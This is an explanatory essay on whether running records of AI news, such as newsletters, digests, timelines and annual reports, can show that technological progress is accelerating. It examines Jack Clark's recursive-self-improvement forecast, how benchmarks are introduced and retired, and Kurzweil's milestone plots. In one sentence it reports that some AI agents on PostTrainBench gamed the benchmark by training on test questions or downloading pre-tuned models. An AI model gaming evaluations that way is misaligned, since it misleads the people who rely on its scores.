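# Running records of AI news as evidence that technological progress is accelerating

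## What is a chronicle of AI developments, and what is it used to prove?

A chronicle of AI developments is a running, selective record of new things that AI systems, and the people who build and use them, have done. Examples include newsletters, daily digests, historical timelines, tallies and annual reports. Each item in the record is called an entry, and the chronicler's rule for choosing entries, written or unwritten, is called the selection rule. Most readers use chronicles to keep up with the field. Some also cite them as evidence about the pace of technology, arguing that progress must be speeding up, and will speed up further, because so much is happening.

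*Welcome to July 16, 2026*, an issue of The Innermost Loop, a daily digest by the scientist and entrepreneur Alex Wissner-Gross, lists Inkling first. Inkling is a 975-billion-parameter model from the startup Thinking Machines Lab. Anyone can download its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and Wissner-Gross rated it the strongest such model in the West. About a day later, the Chinese company Moonshot followed with Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that jumped 17 places to the top of a public ranking for coding. Then a pipeline of five AI reviewers beat human analysis of architecture papers in 15 of 20 blind comparisons. Wissner-Gross introduced these entries with the sentence "The Singularity is open-sourcing itself." The singularity is the supposed point at which AI starts improving itself and progress runs away. A reader who accepts the sentence takes two product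 launches and a research result as signs that it has begun.

AINews (2026), another daily digest, led with the same Inkling launch and headed its issue "a quiet day". The launch alone is not enough to tell which of the two headings is right.

### Five kinds of chronicle

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz publishes a long weekly newsletter on AI news, and its contents depend on what he reads. He sorts the news under standing headings such as "They Took Our Jobs", and pairs "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" with a heading for the cases where they don't. He draws on company announcements, papers and many social media posts, and chooses among them without a stated rule. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked his readers for trusting him "to curate". His schedule also affects what appears. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that he was working seven days a week again after a vacation and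 was still behind, because "Too many big things are happening", and he postponed one topic to the following week.

Jack Clark's newsletter, Import AI, is more selective. *Import AI 482* covered four items, three of them research papers, and closed each with a passage headed "Why this matters". In these passages, Clark presents narrow findings as evidence of something larger. For example, he treated a benchmark for tuning software on Huawei chips as an ingredient for Chinese AI systems that build themselves. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, so he reports on an industry in which he also competes.

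Daily digests cover more news with less commentary, and some of their editors disclose part of their method. AINews lists the sources it searched, which in the July issue were 12 subreddits and 544 Twitter accounts. The 2 January issue had also listed 24 Discord servers, with 3,051 messages, but these were gone by the 23 June issue, so the search had narrowed within six months while the title stayed the same. A list of sources also doesn't show how editors choose items from them. The January issue, for example, announced "A controversial EXclusion by us today", about a new paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

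Glonce (2026) prints a score beside each entry, based on ratings for qualities such as impact, novelty, surprise and credibility. Its edition of 23 November gave 80 to OpenAI's release of internal figures on how well its models predict text, and 68 to an experiment in which two leading models fully completed fewer than one in ten tasks at a simulated software company. Readers can at least see from the scores what the digest rewards, and from the second entry that it includes failures. Ben Linford's Century Report instead links entries into dated "arcs", which present each new item as part of a trend. For example, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) placed the day's price news in an arc called "Machine judgment is being priced toward zero".

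Historical timelines reach back much further. Globaïa's *Artificial Intelligence Timeline*, from an organisation that makes science visualisations, listed 529 events when its compilers last updated it in April 2026. It starts with tic-tac-toe, dated to 1300 BC, and ends with future milestones. The compilers drew on Wikipedia, an earlier list of their own, and two research groups that publish data, Epoch AI and Our World in Data. They label each event's significance, for example as "minor" or "notable". The description at the top of the file gives no rule for inclusion, and the entries include the Golem of Prague, *Frankenstein* and an eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside.

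A tally counts one kind of event. The most cited recent example covers problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed during the twentieth century. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them in 2023, and his website listed 565 solved and 652 open in August 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, started a community page that records where AI tools have contributed. The main criteria for inclusion are that the problem is on Bloom's list and that an AI helped. The page includes warnings about its use, and The Decoder reported Tao's caution that the problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude". Journalists still cite the total, though Scientific American added that most of the help had consisted of searching the literature.

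Annual reports are the slowest and best staffed of these records. Stanford HAI, a university institute, produces the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* under a steering committee of academics and industry figures that includes Clark. Epoch AI, GitHub, LinkedIn, McKinsey and others supply data. Many of the report's figures can be compared between years. Documented AI incidents, for example, rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. But the editors chose the fifteen "Top Takeaways" at the front, which most readers will remember, without stating a rule for the selection.

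### Four claims from one list

People cite chronicles as evidence for four claims. The first is that AI has reached a level of ability where it can do a certain thing. The second is that its ability is changing at some rate. A stronger claim is that progress is accelerating, meaning that this rate is rising. The strongest is a forecast that the rate will keep rising.

Writers often move from one to the next without saying so. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, listed the news of six days in November 2026. A mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859. Anthropic and OpenAI had posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory five hours apart. A historian had used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to name the likely artist of an anonymous 1808 sketchbook in 22 minutes. Bauschard acknowledged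 that some items might not hold up. He wrote that his argument "rests on a pattern" in which AI now produces new knowledge and some of that knowledge goes into building better AI.

One sound entry is enough to support a claim about what AI can do. The Riemann proof exists in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This entry alone shows that AI can do mathematics of that order with an expert guiding it, but it is weak evidence about other abilities. Stanford HAI recorded a gold medal for an AI system at the International Mathematical Olympiad and, in the same paragraph, a top model that read analog clocks correctly 50.1% of the time.

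Calculating a rate of progress requires two measurements of the same ability at known dates. Bauschard's "real headline" was a gap of three months. Anthropic had reported in August that Claude had improved a decades-old bound connected with the Riemann hypothesis, and the full proof followed in November. The gap is striking, but a better bound and a complete proof are different achievements with no common scale to compare them, so the dates alone don't give a rate. Some entries do contain one. Linford cited an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems, has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or roughly thirteenfold each year.

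Showing that progress is accelerating means comparing at least two rates, which takes at least three measurements. Careful compilers can miss this as easily as enthusiasts. Stanford HAI opened its takeaways with the statement that AI capability "is not plateauing. It is accelerating". The supporting figure was a rise on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in a single year. That rise is fast, but showing acceleration would require comparing it with the change in the year before.

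Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports on a study of Anthropic published in November 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that capabilities had lately advanced about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Even the low end of that range is faster than the earlier rate.

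A chronicle can also record someone else's statement about acceleration. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) led with a warning in Anthropic's stock-market filing that the company might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The strength of such an entry as evidence depends on Anthropic's knowledge and candour, and the forty other items in the same week's news do not add to it.

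The forecast needs more than evidence of a past speed-up. A rate that has doubled may stay where it is, double again or fall back, and METR's two periods are compatible with all three outcomes. Expecting a further rise requires a cause and some reason to think that it will keep operating. The usual proposed cause is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. METR judged that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up. It also observed no bottleneck that would stop the process, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

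Mowshowitz drew from this what he called a "naive extrapolation" to full recursive self-improvement in less than a year, and conceded in the same post that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. Ten days later, he wrote in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year "if trends continue and we don't slow down", and added, "We also might not." The forecast depends mostly on trends continuing without a slowdown. A week of news can make that feel more plausible, but the case for it has to come from what is known about how AI research is done and what limits it.

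### Ten results a month

It is easy to confuse a growing list with a growing rate. Suppose one chronicler records 10 notable results every month, while another, in a different field, records 10, then 12, 14 and 16 in successive months. Both lists get longer, but only the second grows at an increasing rate.

| Month | Steady field: new results | Steady field: total | Rising field: new results | Rising field: total |
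|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 12 | 22 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 14 | 36 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 16 | 52 |

Both lists get longer every month. The steady list grows by ten results a month, so its acceleration is zero. After three years it would hold 360 results, and someone scrolling through it could easily think the field was speeding up. In the rising field, the monthly number grows by two each time, and that increase is the acceleration. Even then, the fifth month's number won't necessarily be 18.

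The choice of scale also matters. In percentage terms, the rising field's monthly output grew by 20%, then about 17%, then about 14%, so someone who thinks in growth rates would call the same series a slowdown. Both descriptions are correct, and anyone arguing about acceleration should say which they mean.

This argument assumes that a "notable result" in month four is as big an advance as one in month one, and that the chronicler looked equally hard each time. Real entries are rarely so uniform. Stanford HAI found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, so a count of releases would have suggested that AI progress was slowing, even though scores on several hard benchmarks rose sharply in 2025.

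### Units other than the entry

Researchers who want a firmer measure of progress usually start from benchmark scores, because the tasks stay the same while the systems change. But benchmarks saturate, meaning that scores get too close to the maximum to show further progress. If the best score rises from 50% to 95% in one year, it can rise by at most five points the next year, however much the systems improve.

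An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. At that reliability, a system with a four-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person four hours. If the horizon grows from one hour to two, four and eight at equal intervals, each gain in hours is larger than the last, but the doubling time stays constant. Disputes about acceleration on this measure are therefore generally about whether the doubling time is getting shorter.

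A capabilities index gives each model a single score, estimated from its results on many benchmarks, so harder tests can replace easier ones as those saturate. METR's estimate of a doubled rate at Anthropic relied on such an index. The systematic alternatives to a chronicle are trends in such measures, studies inside AI companies, expert panels, and forecasting tournaments, where organisers score predictions on defined questions once the outcomes are known.

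## How do chroniclers argue from the news to a forecast of acceleration?

Most chroniclers leave readers to get from the news to a forecast themselves, but Jack Clark wrote out that step in *Import AI 455* in May 2026. He gave a probability of at least 60% that AI research and development would run without human involvement by the end of 2028, by which he meant that there would be an AI system "powerful enough that it could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". He gave 30% for 2027.

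Strictly, this is a forecast about a level of ability. It matters to the argument about pace because a forecast of further acceleration needs a cause, and an AI system that builds a better one would be such a cause. Clark made the connection himself in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), describing a trend in which, "if anything, the speed will accelerate further".

### From writing code to building a successor

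Clark argues that because AI systems are software, AI that can write and test software can do part of the work of making AI. His main evidence is SWE-Bench, a test in which systems must fix real faults reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. He also argues that AI systems can work independently for longer. By his figures, the time horizon of the best systems grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. Researchers spend much of their day on tasks that take a few hours, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, and these tasks now fall within that horizon.

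He also looks at skills that are particular to AI research. These are the main scores he cites:

| Test | What the AI system must do | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench | Fix reported faults in real software | About 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (April 2026) |
| CORE-Bench | Reproduce a paper's results from its code | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| MLE-Bench | Build systems for 75 machine learning contests | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
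| PostTrainBench | Improve small language models by further training | None given | 25–28% (April 2026); humans 51% |
| Anthropic's training task | Speed up code that trains a small model | 2.9 times faster (May 2025) | 52 times faster (April 2026) |

PostTrainBench comes closest to what Clark is forecasting, because the AI agent has to improve another model. The human score of 51% comes from versions of the same models tuned by their developers' researchers. The best agents scored about half that.

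The training task produced the most dramatic number. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code run four times faster, while Claude Mythos Preview made it run 52 times faster on average. A month later, Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro cautioned in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it is not a real-world training speed-up.

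The essay's argument depends on the premise that AI research is mostly incremental. In Clark's account, big ideas such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come along rarely. In between, researchers enlarge a system that works, see what breaks, fix it and enlarge it again. If that is most of the job, an AI system with no original ideas could still improve itself, though more slowly than one that had them. Clark adds that companies are trying hard to automate AI research. OpenAI wanted an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and the startup Recursive Superintelligence had just raised $500 million for this purpose.

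Clark uses no base rate and assigns no weights to these steps, so his 60% is a judgement he made after a great deal of reading. He says he didn't go higher for 2027 because research may need a kind of creativity that AI had not yet shown. He also commits himself further than most chroniclers by saying that if no such system exists by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current technology has some fundamental deficiency and that people will have to invent a way past it.

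### When can flawed evidence add up?

Clark knows that every benchmark has faults, so he assembles what he calls a "mosaic view" and looks at the aggregate trend rather than any single data point. This is a respectable way to reason, and scientists do it whenever they average noisy measurements, but it works only if the faults are largely independent.

Suppose each benchmark misstates true progress by about 20 points, some too high and some too low. If the errors are independent, the average of *n* benchmarks has a typical error of 20/√*n*, which is 4 points for 25 benchmarks. Now suppose half of the variance (the average squared error) comes from one flaw shared by all the benchmarks. The typical error of the average becomes 20 × √(0.5 + 0.5/*n*). With 25 benchmarks that is 14.4 points, and adding more can't bring it below 14.1. If the shared flaw always pushes in the same direction, averaging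 doesn't remove any of it.

Some of the faults Clark mentions are independent of each other. About 6% of the labels in part of ImageNet, an image-recognition test, are wrong or ambiguous, but that has no bearing on CORE-Bench. Other faults affect most of his evidence. Nearly all of his tests have results that a computer can check, whereas choosing what to research does not. He concedes that having checkable results makes one of his examples, writing efficient code for AI chips, unusually well suited to AI.

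Clark's own selection was another common influence on the evidence. In *Import AI 458*, he described pointing an AI system at his newsletter's archive and asking for everything he had covered that looked like AI research and development. The search saved him a lot of time and could have returned failures as well as successes. But the archive holds what he found worth writing about over ten years, and he then chose from the results.

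### Why almost every benchmark climbs steeply

The most serious common flaw in these arguments comes from how researchers introduce and replace benchmarks. They have little reason to publish a test that AI systems already pass, so they release new ones while scores are low. Writers cite a test as its scores rise, and once scores approach the maximum, researchers build a harder one. A collection of benchmarks gathered this way will show many steep rises in scores even if AI is improving at a constant pace.

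A simple model shows how. Imagine that AI ability grows steadily, and that every year researchers launch a new test on which the best system scores 12%. With a standard S-shaped relation between ability and score, the best score on each test might go like this:

| Time since launch | Best score | Gain over six months |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 12% | – |
| 6 months | 27% | 15 points |
| 12 months | 50% | 23 points |
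| 18 months | 73% | 23 points |
| 24 months | 88% | 15 points |

Every test would show the same climb from 12% to 88%. During the first year, the gains would also get bigger, even though ability grew by the same amount in each period. If progress ran at half the speed, the climb would take four years and the chart would have the same shape. The height of the climb is therefore poor evidence about pace, and its duration is better evidence if the tests started out about equally hard.

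Clark's figures allow a rough check for acceleration. Converting the percentages to odds of success makes tests with different starting scores easier to compare. On SWE-Bench, the odds doubled about every three months between late 2023 and April 2026. They doubled about every 2.4 months on CORE-Bench, released in September 2024, and about every five months on MLE-Bench, released a month later. Progress was fast on all three, but the fastest and slowest rates come from tests of almost the same age, so differences between the tests outweigh any difference between periods. Clark also gives only a first and a last score for each test, which is too few to show acceleration.

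Anthropic's training task has four measurements. Between the two results in the table, Claude models reached 16.5 times in November 2025 and 30 times in February 2026. The multiple grew by about 34% a month in the first interval, 22% in the second and 32% in the third, which is very rapid and roughly steady growth. The same series looks like a dramatic acceleration when measured by the amount added each month, because the multiple rose by 2.3 a month, then 4.5, then 11.

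A benchmark's life cycle can mislead sceptics too, if they pick benchmarks at the start of it. *Will We See AI with Recursive Self Improvement in 2028?*, a critical reply to Clark, relied on ProgramBench, in which an AI system must rebuild a whole program from its compiled version and documentation. Every model tested had scored 0% when the benchmark came out in May 2026. By the autumn, Clark was citing ProgramBench to support his own case, because Claude Opus 5.5 had fully rebuilt 18.5% of the programs and passed more than 95% of the tests on 70.5% of them.

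In October, Clark told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok to pick a part of science, find a test for it and look at the scores. He said they would see "sudden and steep increases in capability, everywhere you look". They probably would, partly because of the life cycle of benchmarks. But a low starting score can't explain his best example that day. Physicists had compiled 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored in the high eighties, in percent, at the first attempt. When the physicists checked the problems where its answers differed from theirs, they found several errors of their own, and its score rose to 49 out of 50. The result is strong evidence of a level of ability, but it doesn't show a rate of improvement because there is no earlier score to compare it with.

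### The missing ingredient

In May, Clark also set out evidence against his forecast. In 2016 AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, surprised experts with the thirty-seventh move of a game against one of the world's best players. "Move 37" became the standard example of machine insight. Clark pointed out that nothing more impressive had replaced it in ten years, and called this a "weakly bearish signal". He was also cautious about early AI results in mathematics, because the field might be unusually suited to AI. By October, he could cite solutions that AI had helped to propose for long-standing problems, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, and the Riemann proof followed in November. At least in mathematics, the lack of a successor to Move 37 is now a much weaker argument against his forecast.

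He also separated engineering from research. He thought AI could already automate large parts of AI engineering, and perhaps all of it, but nobody yet knew how much of the research it could do. He and his critics disagree mainly on this point.

The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* includes a response from Herbie Bradley, an AI researcher who expects AI to take over the work of junior researchers. He doubts that it will soon have the taste and creativity of senior researchers, or be able to plan a long research programme in which each step makes the next possible.

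*Will We See AI with Recursive Self Improvement in 2028?* puts the chance below 10%, but allows that fully automated self-improvement is possible by 2036. One argument is that automating many parts of a process is different from running the whole process. An AI system in charge would have to choose research directions, allocate scarce computing power, interpret ambiguous results and decide whether the new model was safe, with few mistakes at any stage. A system that handles each step correctly 95% of the time has only about a 36% chance of getting through twenty steps without an error. Researchers catch and correct mistakes along the way, and AI agents can do some of that too, so the real odds depend on how reliably they notice mistakes. Clark uses similar arithmetic to warn that a safety technique that is 99.9% accurate would be only about 60% accurate after 500 generations of self-improvement,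 but he doesn't apply it to the chance that self-improvement works at all.

The critic's other main argument is about physical limits. Each new frontier model needs chips, memory, power and a training run that may cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and better code doesn't make factories build faster. On PostTrainBench, some agents raised their scores by training on the test questions or downloading models that somebody else had already tuned. Cheating like this could spoil every later round of a process meant to repeat itself.

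These objections are good reasons to be less confident than Clark, but neither "below 10%" nor his 60% follows from the evidence offered for it. In April, according to a summary on daily.dev, Clark's newsletter had reported that an AI forecaster had doubled his estimate of full automation by the end of 2028, to 30%. People looking at much the same public record therefore gave probabilities that differed by a factor of at least six. The forecast's wording leaves room for more disagreement, because whether a system "could plausibly" build its successor is a matter of opinion. One reader of the critical reply doubted that anyone would ever find out, since Anthropic wouldn't hand over its next model to the current one as an experiment.

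Clark's position at Anthropic also affects how people read him. In June, Fortune (2026) described the company as worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public, and a belief that AI will soon improve itself could help its share price. That is a reason to look hard at his choice of evidence and at results that come only from Anthropic, such as the training task, but not to dismiss public benchmark scores, which others can check. His advice also doesn't always suit a company trying to move fast, since he and Favaro argued in the June article that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development.

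### What Clark has said since May

His public statements soon became firmer. By June he was telling Axios, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), that AI progress would speed up in the coming years, contrary to "some popular opinion". His article with Favaro was more guarded. In its first scenario, the upward curves flatten, either because more data and computing power don't produce good research judgement or because chips and electricity run short. He and Favaro thought this unlikely, since progress had not yet slowed on any capability Anthropic could measure.

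In *Import AI 467*, Clark then reported a test of what he had said was missing. Researchers gave the questions behind two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 and asked the papers' authors to grade its work as they would a conference submission. The authors rejected both attempts. The agent had handled the engineering well, but it settled on a narrow approach early, struggled to abandon ideas that weren't working and contributed nothing new. Clark called this "somewhat bearish" for short timelines and wrote that the singularity could be delayed, though he didn't give a new probability. Two papers are a small sample, and Clark also reported in the same issue that OpenAI had solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science.

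In October, Clark wrote that he now thought full recursive self-improvement was more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. He changed his forecast because of TasteVal, a P-Zero Research benchmark that measures skill at designing experiments and learning from them. On its eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used experiments about 2.3 times as efficiently as human experts (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). AI systems' skill at this had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

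Clark had named creativity as the deciding factor months earlier, so he wasn't just picking the latest impressive result. But TasteVal gives every system a fixed research problem, so it doesn't test whether AI can find a problem worth working on, which is a large part of what Bradley and the critical reply say is missing. The agent in the earlier experiment was also given its questions, and it still failed. An eight-task benchmark with wide uncertainty supports some movement towards 2027, but it doesn't resolve that part of the disagreement.

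About a week later, in the Bangkok speech, Clark went further and said that the singularity had begun. He afterwards defined it as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of the results. This differs from his claim in May because it compares the speed of discovery with the speed of human understanding. Discoveries could come faster than people can understand them even if the rate of discovery stayed constant.

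Even if Clark is right about self-improvement, the acceleration may not last. He gave a long and fair summary of a paper by the researcher Toby Ord, who argues that the time needed to produce each new generation of AI can't shrink to zero. In Ord's account, progress speeds up as AI takes over from human researchers, continues for a while at the faster rate, and eventually levels off as it meets limits in hardware, algorithms or data. Still, if AI made research ten times faster, the middle period would bring a decade of progress every year.

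### The singularity in a suitcase

Alex Wissner-Gross gets from the news to the singularity much more quickly. He opened *Welcome to April 30, 2026*, an issue of The Innermost Loop, with the line "The Singularity now ships in suitcases", because the robot maker 1X had shown its humanoid leaving in a rolling case. In the week of Clark's essay, *Welcome to May 4, 2026* began by announcing that the singularity was about to outpace the minds measuring it. Its entries included a toy spaniel's 31st birthday and salmon that swam farther after exposure to cocaine, along with an AI system solving new research problems and a forecast that five big cloud companies would spend $1.1 trillion in 2027.

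He includes bad news. The April issue mentioned a finding that making AI models warmer in tone raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the May issue reported that South Africa had withdrawn a draft AI policy because it contained invented citations. But these entries don't change the framing. In neither issue does he give a probability or date for the singularity, or say what would count as evidence against it. If 1X had delayed its robot, he could have opened the issue with another item.

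Some of this is obviously meant to be fun, but a few entries are useful evidence once separated from the slogans. *Welcome to April 30, 2026* reported that another robot maker, Figure, had gone from building one humanoid a day to one an hour in 120 days. Anyone can ask Figure for its next production rate and compare. Clark's 60% estimate can also be judged in 2029, whereas the claim about a singularity that ships in suitcases can't be tested.

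### What a chronicle can catch first

The best defence of chronicles is that chroniclers notice developments before anyone has found a way to measure them. In May, Clark wanted to know whether AI was getting better at writing kernels, the low-level code that makes calculations run efficiently on a chip. No benchmark was popular enough to show a trend, but he had a series of items from his newsletter, including work at Meta and research on Huawei's chips. They showed that using AI to write kernels had gone from a curiosity to a competitive field. The items were good evidence that the subject deserved a closer look, though weak evidence about the rate of progress.

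Chronicles also record changes in how people behave. Clark returned from paternity leave in late February 2026 to find that some of his colleagues had stopped writing code and were managing AI agents that wrote it for them. He described this in a lecture at Oxford before Anthropic published its June figures on the subject. In the autumn, he passed on a similar account from engineers at the Chinese company Zhipu. They admitted that they had once used their own model for coding partly out of obligation, but wrote that it was now an indispensable partner and "moving steadily toward replacing us". No benchmark measures whether engineers like using their own product, and an annual report would probably leave out a remark like theirs.

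Chroniclers can also cover more than a benchmark, which tests only the tasks its designers thought of. A chronicler can report a mathematical proof, a robot factory and a new security flaw together in the same week, and may see a connection that specialists miss. Working this quickly and broadly leaves less time for checking, so some early reports will turn out to be wrong.

If a chronicle keeps its dates and references, researchers can later partly correct for what it left out. After the AI system had searched his archive, Clark asked it to graph data from the papers he had cited, and then to make 20 more graphs. It read a few hundred papers and found some benchmarks he had never seen. Another researcher could search the same archive with a stricter selection rule and add back the tests that showed little progress.

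## Do lists of historic milestones show that technology is accelerating?

Well before daily AI digests existed, people used lists of events to argue that technology was accelerating. The best-known version starts with the Big Bang. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Theodore Modis, a physicist who runs a forecasting consultancy, collected thirteen sets of major turning points in the history of the universe, life and technology, and used the spacing between them to estimate how fast complexity was growing.

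The American inventor Ray Kurzweil used Modis's data in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which put the singularity at about 2045. For each event, he plotted the number of years until the next event against the number of years before the present. Both axes were logarithmic, with each mark ten times the one before. The points lay close to a straight line, with gaps shrinking from billions of years between the earliest events to decades between the latest. Kurzweil took the line to mean that change had been speeding up for ten billion years.

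### From 302 events to 28

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, explained that he made the list from about fifteen timelines, most of which covered only one specialist's period. Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar was the only one with dates from the Big Bang to the twentieth century. The Nobel laureate biochemist Paul Boyer supplied another complete list but gave no dates. Modis wrote that he had dated one list himself and that another consisted of his own guesses, both heavily influenced by the other timelines. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class.

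The timelines contained 302 events. Modis sorted them into periods and merged each cluster of events from different lists into one "canonical" milestone, dated at roughly the average of its events, which left 28 milestones. The periods were logarithmic, so they were wider further back in time, and this affected what he merged. A single milestone, dated to 430 million years ago, combines the Cambrian explosion (the rapid appearance of most major animal groups) with the first trees, reptiles and insects. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who was compiling his own list, dated the Cambrian explosion alone to between 510 and 590 million years ago. Among recent events, Modis kept the transistor and the Internet as separate milestones 45 years apart.

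He then assumed that all the milestones were equally important, and defined importance as the amount of change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. The amount of change is therefore a constant divided by that time. A milestone followed by a 50-year gap counts as ten times as much change as one followed by a 500-year gap, whatever the two events were. The result depends entirely on the gaps, which depend on which events the compilers included.

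### Events spaced evenly on a logarithmic ruler

*Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts*, a blog post from January 2006, showed that an ordinary habit of list-makers would produce Kurzweil's line. Someone who wants to fit billions of years on one page and include the present will probably use a logarithmic timeline, which gives the period from 10,000 to 1,000 years ago as much room as the period from 100 to 10 years ago. If the compiler fills the timeline evenly, with one event for each power of ten, the events will fall along Kurzweil's line.

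| Years before the present | Years until the next event | Gap divided by age |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 90 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | – | – |

If each event is ten times as old as the next, the gap between them is always 90% of the older event's age. More generally, if each event is *r* times as old as the next, an event of age *a* is followed by a gap of *a* × (1 − 1/*r*). Taking logarithms gives log(gap) = log(*a*) + a constant, which is a straight line with a slope of one, whatever the events are.

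A compiler working in 1600 could have done the same with events from about 8400 BC, AD 600, 1500, 1590 and 1599. The gaps would again be 9,000, 900, 90 and 9 years, and change would seem to be accelerating towards a climax in 1600. As the post points out, someone living then would have listed as many momentous events from the preceding century as people now list for the twentieth, whereas a modern compiler might reduce them all to "the Reformation". Modis's list, for example, combines the Renaissance, printing, the European discovery of the Americas and the scientific method into one milestone, then has nothing until the industrial revolution.

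Some modern lists favour recent events even more plainly. *The headline actually was "This chart shows every major technological innovation..."* (2018) discusses a chart from the bank Barclays, covering a century and a half, that included Bitcoin and the Bitcoin cash machine but neither the aeroplane nor the telephone. (Recency is only one of several biases in current AI records.)

Modis raised a similar doubt at the end of his 2012 chapter. Someone had told him that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and concluded that fading memory alone could explain the pattern in his milestones. His list has since come to include social media, which shares the latest milestone with AI and big data in Modis (2026), *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*.

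None of this proves that technology hasn't accelerated. Archaeologists know from the tools themselves, not from anyone's memory, that stone tools changed very little over hundreds of thousands of years. The past two centuries plainly brought more new technology than any two centuries of the Stone Age. But the straight line adds almost nothing to this evidence, because it would appear whether or not the pace had changed during the past few centuries.

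### Kurzweil's defence

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier raised the problem of selection before Kurzweil's book came out. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, Lanier (2000) asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fitted his curves. He wrote that a pessimist could start with Sputnik, continue through Apollo and the space shuttle to recent Mars mission failures, and conclude that space exploration was winding down. He also recalled that someone in the 1960s could have plotted American independence, the Civil War, women's suffrage, civil rights and the anti-war movement, and forecast a moral singularity for about 1969.

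After the book appeared, the blogger Kevin Drum extended one of Kurzweil's charts, which stopped about 30 years before the present, up to the present day. He reported in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* that inventions big enough to overturn a whole way of doing things should by then have been arriving about once a week. Drum agreed with Kurzweil that machines would become intelligent, so he wasn't looking for a reason to dismiss the book.

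Kurzweil replied by email that nobody should extend a line on a log-log plot. A logarithmic axis counting years before the present cannot show future dates. He had included the plot only to show that change had accelerated in the past. He based his forecasts on charts with an ordinary time axis, such as one of how quickly people adopted the telephone, television and mobile phone, and on an analysis of the physical limits of computing.

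This is a fair answer to Drum. Kurzweil's forecast does rest mainly on trends in computing, and a reader can judge it on those trends and on his record of dated predictions. But the reply doesn't address the other problem, which is that Kurzweil still offers the plot as evidence of past acceleration even though evenly spaced entries would produce the same one.

### Two lists with no sources in common

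A better defence is that people who compiled lists separately got the same result. Merging fifteen timelines can't establish this, because Modis wrote or dated some of them himself. Panov's list is much stronger evidence. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, found that Modis and Panov had worked at almost the same time, in Geneva and Moscow, without knowing of each other. They had no sources in common. Of Panov's 30 references, 18 were by Russian scientists writing in Russian, while Modis used only Western sources.

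Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run history in Moscow, also found that Modis's and Panov's lists contain quite different events. Only one milestone, the origin of life four billion years ago, has more or less the same name and date in both. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, and few of them match.

Korotayev then converted the gaps into rates, as Panov had done, by dividing one year by the time to the next milestone. For Modis's milestones, the best-fitting curve was

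*y* = 2.054 / (2029 − *t*)

where *t* is the calendar year and *y* is the number of milestones per year. The curve gives about one milestone per thousand years around AD 29 and one per century around 1829, and it becomes infinite in 2029. Panov's list gave almost the same curve, with 1.886 on top and a singularity in 2027. In both cases R², the share of the variation that the curve accounts for, was about 0.999. Korotayev had distrusted such lists because of their choice of events and their dates, and he began to take them seriously when he saw how closely the results agreed.

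Spacing milestones evenly on a logarithmic timeline would also produce this striking agreement. If the gap after each event is a fixed fraction of the event's age, the rate is a constant divided by the age, which is the form of Korotayev's curve. In the example with powers of ten, the constant is 1.11. A constant of 2.054 means that each milestone is slightly more than half as old as the one before it. Two people who had never met could easily both give each order of magnitude about the same number of entries. That would also explain why they agreed so well on the spacing and so poorly on the events, although two samples from a history that really was accelerating might do the same.

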